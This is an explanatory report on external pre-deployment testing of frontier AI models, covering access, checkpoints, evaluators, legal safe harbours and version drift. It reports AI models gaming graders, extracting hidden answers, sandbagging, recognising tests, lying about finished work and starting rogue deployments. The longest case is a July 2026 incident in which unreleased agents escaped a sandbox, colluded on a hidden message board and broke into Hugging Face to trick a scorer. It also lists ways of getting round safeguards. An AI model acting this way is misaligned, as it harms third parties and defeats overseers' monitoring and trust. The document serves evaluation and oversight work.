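# Pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models and the developer cooperation it requires

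## What is external pre-deployment testing, and who carries it out?

In external pre-deployment testing, people who do not work for the company that built an AI model examine it before its public release. The testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test these models extensively themselves. External evaluators, which may be government institutes or independent organisations, then repeat, extend or check part of that work, mostly on biological weapons, hacking, and how a model behaves when it works for hours with little supervision. The practice is only a few years old. It depends on the developer's consent, because an unreleased model runs on the developer's servers and outsiders cannot examine it until they are given access.

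One argument for external testing is that a company grading its own model has a commercial interest in the result. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay by the British government's testing institute, adds that a state body can bring national security expertise to the tests, and that repeated testing helps governments prepare for future developments. The institute considers the science of evaluation too young for any evaluator to certify a model as safe. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said that it is very difficult to make results hold outside the specific settings of a test. He still thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

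### Versions, access and behaviour

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The weights change throughout training, so developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a checkpoint and the deadline for findings.

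Some versions of a model exist mainly for special purposes. A fine-tuned version is an existing model trained further on a small set of examples, such as a few hundred solved virology questions, to improve it at that kind of task. A helpful-only version has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, so it would try to help a biologist with a dangerous experiment when the public version would decline.

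Testers mostly work through an API, an interface by which a program sends text to a model and receives its reply. Those who see only inputs and outputs have black-box access. White-box access adds the weights or the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing a reply. A tester might search these for a sign that the model distinguishes a test from real use. Access to the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer, falls between the two. Ordinary users often see only a summary of this reasoning, but a tester with the raw text may find, for example, a plan to exploit a flaw in the grading.

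Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it must answer in a single message may pass once the tester gives it a command line and lets it retry. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by the model, such as giving a wrong answer to a chemistry question it could have answered correctly. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might note in its chain of thought that a scenario looks staged and then behave well, so the tester learns little about how it would behave elsewhere. NPR quotes an open statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who fears that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

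### What a test can examine

Capability tests measure what a model could do for someone trying to get the most out of it. UK AISI uses several methods. Automated question sets cover many topics and require few resources. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, often as a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find a hidden marker in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model with their own scenarios. Human uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools, such as an internet search. The institute starts with the methods that require the fewest resources and moves to more demanding ones when a result looks worrying. The last stage can take several weeks.

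Safeguard tests check whether a model's refusals and the filters around it work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, uses a set of 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts and responded correctly to 99 per cent of the safe ones. The best performers refuse more than 90 per cent of the high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with filters outside the model.

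To test capabilities, testers want the safeguards off, because a refusal hides what the model can do, but to test the safeguards, they want them exactly as the public will encounter them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes biology and cybersecurity testers working with models both with and without mitigations. Lowering safeguards also creates risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of the test during recent cyber evaluations at two outside partners.

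Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do, including whether it lies, exceeds its instructions or hides its mistakes, even when no one has asked for harm. They can be hard to separate from capability tests in practice, because a model that cheats can distort the measurement of its ability. METR (2026), the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research, encountered this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same test software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with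 cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

Fourth, evaluators can test the developer's own controls, meaning its monitoring, security and reasoning about risk. For this they may need documents and conversations more than access to the model. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, and later a revised version, to check the company's argument about its model. OpenAI arranged a similar review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The company had fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside organisations could have repeated that work, so OpenAI had outside reviewers criticise the method, and it changed the final procedure in response. The Frontier Model Forum's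 *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the view of an association of developers, classes such reviews as "confirmation" and reserves "robustness" for tests in which outsiders apply their own methods.

Controls also pose the hardest access problem. In its GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR found the model's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught incidents while monitoring its internal deployment (the company's own use of a model, often before release) and had shared them. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If the next model misbehaves less, however, it may have improved or it may have learned to evade the monitors. METR says that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

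### The testers and their legal standing

Governments run two of the main testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. It says it receives £66 million a year. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models and works "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. It has no power to demand a model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator with that power, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In August 2026 the government declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

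Its American counterpart was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and left its main tasks largely unchanged, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its assessment of a Chinese model released in June 2026 still carries the name CAISI. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page of its parent agency, NIST, describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing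 Agreements With 3 Companies*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, and adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

The private evaluators have only the standing their contracts give them. METR focuses on software and AI research tasks that a model does on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly acts against its developers' intentions. SecureBio covers biology, and Irregular covers cyberattacks. Transluce, a research nonprofit, has agreed to examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations for gaps, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard on testing conditions and conflicts of interest, and SecureBio bases its own rules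 on it.

Money is a sensitive issue in such a small field. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that no payment depends on the result. METR refuses payment but accepts access and free use of models. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, it concedes that these give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". That seems right as a description of the law, because if a private evaluator declines the terms, the developer can release the model anyway.

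### One engagement from contract to system card

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is a typical example of external pre-deployment testing. Such work begins with a contract. Under the sample clauses that OpenAI has published, assessors keep the right to use their findings for non-commercial research but must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The outputs of an unreleased model, and any work the assessor produces with it, are OpenAI's confidential information until the model is released.

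Next the evaluator needs access to the model. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April, with the API's usual filter for biological content turned off. Developers vary in what they provide at this stage. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint and a version it calls "railfree", the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for outside assessors, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

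SecureBio then tested the later checkpoint on four sets of questions. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions on practical laboratory work, and SecureBio ran it at least ten times to average out chance. The model scored 52 per cent, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. It also worked through longer agent tasks, using a command line, Python and some specialist biology software.

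SecureBio staff read transcripts of the agent runs. Scores alone would have shown that the model refused many of the tasks, but the transcripts showed that it sometimes declined in its first sentence and then gave part of the answer anyway. It also lost marks through trivial errors, such as bad indentation in a script. In addition to the automated tests, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two checkpoints, looking for the point at which they stopped refusing.

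SecureBio could not say how well the released product would refuse dangerous requests, because the filters had deliberately been turned off for its tests. It also did not systematically test whether a determined user could break the safeguards. Even with the filters off, the model's trained refusals left too few completed runs on one set of agent tasks to judge its ability on them.

Once the evaluator has its findings, the developer reviews them. METR has been unusually frank about this step. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, with an informal understanding that they would check for confidential material and not interfere with the conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on non-public information, and that the public should therefore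 not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

Most readers learn about an external testing engagement only from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, SecureBio ran its biology and biosecurity evaluations on two pre-release checkpoints from 2 to 9 April. SecureBio's own report is many pages long and includes the scores and their caveats.

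### How the practice began

The first well-known tests date from early 2023, when ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, examined GPT-4 and Claude before release. METR later said that these tests, which many people had taken for audits, were "informal pilots" or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements, with no formal expectation that the findings would affect a decision to deploy. ARC also had too little access to GPT-4. It had several early versions but could not fine-tune them, and it never had the final version, which OpenAI described as more capable in relevant respects. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgment would require both fine-tuning and access to the final version.

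Governments became involved in pre-deployment testing in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Politico and British press releases reported that the leading companies had promised to share models with the new UK AISI before release, though critics found no specific commitment in the published statement. UK AISI announced in a February 2024 progress report that pre-deployment testing had begun. Within months, critics complained that the laboratories were not sharing their models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The complaints had some basis, since METR's list of its own evaluations has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024. Google, however, had let outside groups test a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks, with safety filters they could turn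 off.

The situation improved in the second half of 2024. In August, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI had promised the US institute early access to its next frontier model. By the end of the year, the US and UK institutes had carried out a joint pre-deployment test, according to NIST's news listings. The UK institute had tested 16 models by the end of its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*.

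Much of what testers ask for is still what the GPT-4 pilot lacked. They want an early checkpoint that is close to what the public will get, enough days to work on it, and access deep enough for the question at hand, which may mean filters off, raw reasoning or the weights. They also need help from the developer's staff when something breaks, and information they can't get by prompting the model, such as how the company trained it or what went wrong when the company's own employees used it. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which an evaluator can in principle do from anywhere. But ITPro reports that researchers from Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will work at OpenAI, and developers have begun to speak of embedded evaluators, outsiders who spend a period inside the company with access to its systems and staff. Do any of these five needs require a tester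 to be on site, or could a contract and a secure connection meet them all?

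## What can outsiders test without the developer's help?

Outsiders can test open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download and run, without any agreement with the developer. They can also test closed models after release, through the same interface as paying customers. The testing evaluators have done in these two situations is the baseline for judging how much a developer's cooperation adds.

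### Models with published weights

METR labels three of the evaluations on its list "no company involvement". They appeared between February and June 2025 and cover two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. METR labels every other entry a partnership.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR reports testing R1 on 76 tasks in hacking, AI research, software engineering and self-replication. R1 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 35 minutes. That was slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview and much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On six harder problems in AI research, with 16 hours for each, it scored at about the 28th percentile of human experts. METR concluded that the leading open-weight models were about seven months behind the state of the art.

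METR was less sure what R1 could do with better preparation. The model did not support function calling, the standard format in which a model sends commands to its tools, so METR had it write commands as blocks of code. Less than a week of such adjustments noticeably raised its scores on practice tasks, and METR thought more work might raise them further. METR also could not rule out sandbagging. It rented R1 from an outside hosting company and discarded about 3 per cent of runs because the connection was unstable. None of these problems arose because DeepSeek withheld access. METR thought further training for agent work would probably improve R1, and it could have tried this without anyone's permission because the weights were public.

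In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights itself and tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields. It first checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI placed the model about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them afterwards to make V4 Pro look worse.

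CAISI made this useful correction to DeepSeek's claims without DeepSeek's help. But CAISI cannot tell from the scores whether V4 Pro was trained on similar public problems or whether DeepSeek reported only the tests that favored its model. The training data might settle the question, but DeepSeek's weights do not include it.

CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks later. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It found the model's general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked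 it to develop an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking or safeguards to compare with these findings.

CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals (abliteration), but CAISI did not test a version with them removed. For comparison, it ran the capability tests on three closed models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, with their system-level safeguards (filters outside the model) disabled. The public cannot disable these filters, so CAISI must have needed help from OpenAI and Anthropic to measure how far GLM-5.2 was behind their models, though it needed nothing from Z.ai to measure GLM-5.2 itself.

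UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) makes a similar comparison on hacking alone, covering GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website. It also ran them ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

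UK AISI could not tell why GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the network attack. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or been unable to keep following a long plan. UK AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals were barely a problem. V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, usually in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

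The British and American institutes used different tasks, and both found GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6 (in UK AISI's case, at least on short tasks). Such agreement is easier to get with an open-weight model because any number of evaluators can test the same weights, which the developer cannot change or withdraw during testing.

### What the weights provide and what they leave out

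Outsiders who have a model's weights have almost all the technical access an evaluator could ask for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which lists examples of adequate access for outside evaluators: a model's activations, its gradients (how its output would shift with small changes to the weights), its logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next words), its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Someone running an open-weight model has the first four and can make the fifth by fine-tuning. Developers of closed models rarely grant outsiders this much access, though UK AISI says that some of its own safety research requires it.

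Testers also choose their own schedule and can work from any country. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had results on GLM-5.2 within nine days of its release. Testers who host the model privately can keep their test questions secret because they send nothing back to the developer.

Money and skill limit what outsiders can test in practice. A large model needs expensive hardware, which may be why some testers rent access to a hosted copy and see only inputs and outputs. Few could match the fine-tuning that OpenAI did on gpt-oss. Evaluators also need time to run the tests. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, said METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, although several stronger ones had come out since.

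Outsiders cannot close other gaps by spending more money. Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on those models' outputs without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Outsiders can look for resemblances between the models, but Z.ai holds the records that would confirm or refute the claim. Outsiders also cannot examine earlier checkpoints, failed safety tests, incidents during internal use or a company's controls without the developer's help. Testing those controls requires access that a downloaded model does not provide. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

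Outsiders also get the weights too late to influence the release. If the developer of a closed model learns of a dangerous capability after release, it can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options once people have downloaded copies.

### Closed models after release

Without the developer's help, outsiders can test a closed model only in the form available to the public. This suits tests of safeguards, and CAISI used the publicly available configuration of the closed models when it tested how they handled dangerous requests. It is a handicap in tests of capability, which need the safeguards off. Even when testing safeguards, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model declined, a separate filter caught the request, or the website cut off the reply (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A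 Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). A developer would need to know which of these happened in order to fix the fault.

Invited testers use a model's raw chain of thought to look for scheming. OpenAI opened it to several of them, according to *Strengthening safety with external testing*, but treats it as a trade secret for everyone else. OpenAI (2026) pays the public for reporting safety flaws and counts any output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning as a flaw, which would include the raw chain of thought.

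Long tests are harder to run without the developer's help. UK AISI allowed each run of its network attack test up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), at about $85 a run for Claude Opus. An institute can afford ten runs at that price. But developers limit how fast an ordinary account can send requests, which slows tests this large, and they can update or retire the model before a tester finishes or anyone can repeat the result.

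Outsiders who try to get round a model's safeguards to test them also risk punishment, because most large developers forbid this in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms typically allow the company to close an account without explanation or to sue. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the researchers found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

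The group knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. It describes one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted work, and he lost hundreds of dollars in fees. The group withheld the details of most other cases to protect the people involved. It acknowledges that its sample is skewed because it leaves out people whom the rules had deterred entirely, and it says that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. The evidence shows that suspensions happened, but it doesn't show how much research never took place. One sign of the effect is that many researchers turned to Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without an account that could be suspended.

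Despite these obstacles, outsiders have found many problems in released closed models. Longpre and colleagues list attacks that worked by translating a request into a less common language, and ways to remove safeguards through a company's own fine-tuning service. Most of these findings concern safeguards, where having only an ordinary account limits testers least.

### The proposal for a safe harbour

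Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises to people who test released models in good faith. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue a researcher who followed its published rules for reporting flaws, and would treat the research as authorised under American computer-crime law. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the developer would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would reinstate any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and leave other users' data alone.

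Criminals might claim to be researchers. The group has a convincing answer for the legal promise. Protection depends on what a person did, judged afterwards, so someone who misused the model would not qualify. The group also insists that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their existing policies. The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company watching an account in real time may see the same prompts from a researcher and an attacker. The group suggests that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, but concedes that this would achieve little if companies chose only a few partners and left out their critics.

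OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its existing legal protection to some research on model safety, though the group found the scope unclear. Three of the group then took the idea to American policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that Congress had encouraged protection for research on security flaws but not yet for research on AI safety. In early 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) still described companies that blocked such research through their terms or suspended people who reported flaws.

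In January 2026, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses published the nearest thing to a common standard. Companies that adopt the framework (HackerOne, 2026) promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. Adoption is voluntary, and when HackerOne announced the framework it named no adopters and listed no protection against account suspension. Each adopter's promise covers only the systems it owns or controls, but a flaw in one model can affect every company that builds on it. At an October 2024 workshop, reported by the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that researchers do not know whom to notify in such cases.

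OpenAI's March 2026 programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) from its public scope. The company handles some of them in private campaigns, which researchers must apply to join. The proposal has therefore been only partly adopted, and researchers still need the company's invitation for the most sensitive tests. Full adoption would make testing safer for outside researchers, but it would not let them switch off filters, see a model's chain of thought or test a model before its release.

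### Which needs remain

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outside testers have almost all the deep access they need. They also no longer have to meet the developer's deadline, though people who want to misuse the model can start on the same day as the testers. Testers need less help from the developer's staff, but may still need some. CAISI was able to use Z.ai's published settings and check its set-up against published scores, while METR had to work out by trial and error how to get R1 to use its tools.

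Testers of an open-weight model can be sure that they have the same version as the public. Without the developer's cooperation, though, they cannot get the model before release or learn how the company trained it, what the company's own tests found or what went wrong inside the company. Outsiders who test a closed model after release no longer face a deadline, but the other four needs remain, and the developer may change the model while they work.

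Open-weight models, which outsiders can examine most freely, are not the most capable. Closed models have led in all of UK AISI's hacking tests since 2023. If evaluators had relied on published weights alone, they would have seen each new level of hacking ability several months after the developers of closed models had it.

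## Which version of the model do testers need, and how early?

Outsiders who download published weights know they are testing the same model as everyone else. Before a release, testers cannot be as sure, because the developer is still changing the model and keeps several versions at once. Even careful testing of the wrong version may lead to conclusions that do not apply to the model the public, or the company's own staff, will use.

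### Matching the version to the question

Checkpoints range from early ones, which developers save partway through training, to near-final ones from the last days or weeks. There are also helpful-only versions and the product that customers use, which is the final model plus the developer's filters, system prompt (standing instructions that come before anything the user writes) and software that lets the model use tools.

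Capability testers need a near-final version that does not refuse, since they cannot learn what a model knows from a refusal. METR (2024) gave several reasons for testing a model with some enhancement rather than as it comes. Thieves or the company's own employees could fine-tune it. Even if nobody can, customers will try prompts and tools that the developer did not think of, so a test of the plain model does not show the most they could get out of it. Finally, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test. Developers accept the general point, and OpenAI switches off its filters when it tests its own models for hacking.

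Safeguard testers need to test the product itself, as close to release as possible, because refusal rates measured on a checkpoint mean little while the developer is still adjusting refusals and adding filters.

The choice is harder for alignment testers because a model's behavior depends heavily on its setup. After an incident in July 2026 in which its models broke out of a test, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the computer systems around it during a hacking exercise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and software. A tester with the product and another with the bare model, which lacks that prompt and software, could therefore reach opposite conclusions that were each correct for the version tested. The product is more relevant to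 the public, and the bare model to anyone worried about what happens inside the company, where staff do run models that way.

### Drift between the tested and the released version

If the developer changes a model after testing ends, the testers' findings apply to a slightly different model from the one the public gets. System cards sometimes disclose this gap, called drift. In the passages miclchen quotes, METR tested "an earlier checkpoint" of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic launched the model on 29 September. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in early April 2026, and OpenAI released the model later that month.

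The GPT-5.5 case looks the least troubling. SecureBio ran its main question sets on the later checkpoint, and having two checkpoints lets a tester see whether ability or refusals are changing, which isn't possible with a single early one. The timing for Sonnet 4.5 is odd, because a week before the launch Anthropic may well have had a later version than the one it gave testers. None of the quoted passages shows how much the tested versions differed from the public releases.

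Developers give testers earlier versions because they keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, and testers who waited for the final version would have little time left to test it.

Late changes to a model can matter a good deal, especially for its behaviour. OpenAI says that much of a model's behaviour takes shape in post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains the model to carry out tasks and follow rules. Two models from the same family can differ in this stage alone. Behaviour can also change abruptly between releases. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for the previous model and 10 per cent for the one before that. The earlier figures gave no sign of such a rise. These are separate models,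 and two neighbouring checkpoints of one model would probably differ less, but the change is a reason not to assume that an alignment result will still hold after further training.

When a model changes after testing, the obvious remedy is to test the new version. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. OpenAI gave its testers successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024 until late June, more than a month after the launch. But a full second round takes about as long as the first, and the developer may have changed the model again by then. It is easier to repeat automated question sets than work like the 22 hours that SecureBio's biologists spent in conversation with GPT-5.5.

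A developer can instead tell the testers what it changed. If it has only adjusted refusals, a biology tester could keep the capability scores and discard the refusal rates. But the tester has to take the developer's word for this, and the developer may not know every effect of a change. Unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents played a large part in the July incident, and OpenAI believes the agents began sending them as a side effect of being trained to work together on permitted tasks. An honest list of changes would have included that training but not the side effect.

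Comparing scores requires less trust. The tester runs a short, fixed set of tests on both the checkpoint and the final version, and if the scores differ by no more than chance, the findings from longer tests of the checkpoint probably still hold. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a similar comparison for GPT-5.5, between a "representative final checkpoint" and both earlier checkpoints and two older models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The method can detect only changes in what the tests measure, so equal virology scores are no evidence that a model cheats as rarely as it did a week earlier. Someone also has to judge whether the checkpoint is representative of the release. Outsiders can check that judgement after release through an ordinary account, but only with the filters on.

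### Dangers that come before release

In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* disputed the assumption behind all of these remedies, that a model becomes dangerous when it is released. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main risk is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm other people while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model in secret, or the model could pursue goals that nobody gave it, even during training. METR pointed out that training is also harder to undo than release. A company can end the risk from public access by withdrawing the model, but once the weights exist, thieves can steal them even if nobody is using them.

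METR still thought pre-deployment testing was probably necessary. It wanted developers to forecast what their next models could do, secure their weights, disclose more about unreleased models and, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities "before widespread internal usage".

Companies now rely on their own models far more than they did then. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing code internally grew a hundredfold in six months. In May 2026 METR published a study of how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use unreleased models. METR concluded that models at all four companies could start a small "rogue deployment", in which copies run without the company's knowledge, but would make too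 many mistakes to keep one hidden from a serious investigation. As 80,000 Hours notes, testing the model alone could not have established this, because the opportunity to start a rogue deployment depends on how secure the company's systems are.

### The Hugging Face incident

Two months later, unreleased models did serious damage outside the company that built them. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It had tried to isolate them from the internet, but the agents (copies of a model that work on a task with tools) got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI, the agents gained access to credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

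In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, studied records that OpenAI provided. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that those with impossible tasks could trick it into passing them.

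Most of the activity came from a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few OpenAI staff used this model, and the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller share of the activity and ran without the filters it has in public use.

The trouble had started in training two months before. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Later that month an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging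 Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

On 29 September Apollo Research wrote that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is clearly right for the research model, if only because a developer has no reason to run a pre-release test on a model it doesn't plan to release. It is only partly right for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's pre-deployment test had already found that Sol cheated more than any public model METR had run, which was fair warning of the same behavior. METR was also somewhat reassured by OpenAI's record of catching incidents through internal monitoring, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI later worked out that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before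 the break-in.

It is unclear whether outsiders would have caught the problem by testing earlier. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that probing of out-of-bounds systems and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as training went on. A tester who compared checkpoints might have seen the same rise, but OpenAI found it with monitors that it had improved in hindsight. Also, 93 per cent of the tasks on the message board were among 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, so a tester whose tasks all had solutions could easily have missed the behaviour. OpenAI's own staff saw signs of it in May, so the company needed a better way to act on warnings at least as much as it needed another test.

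### What an earlier test might reveal

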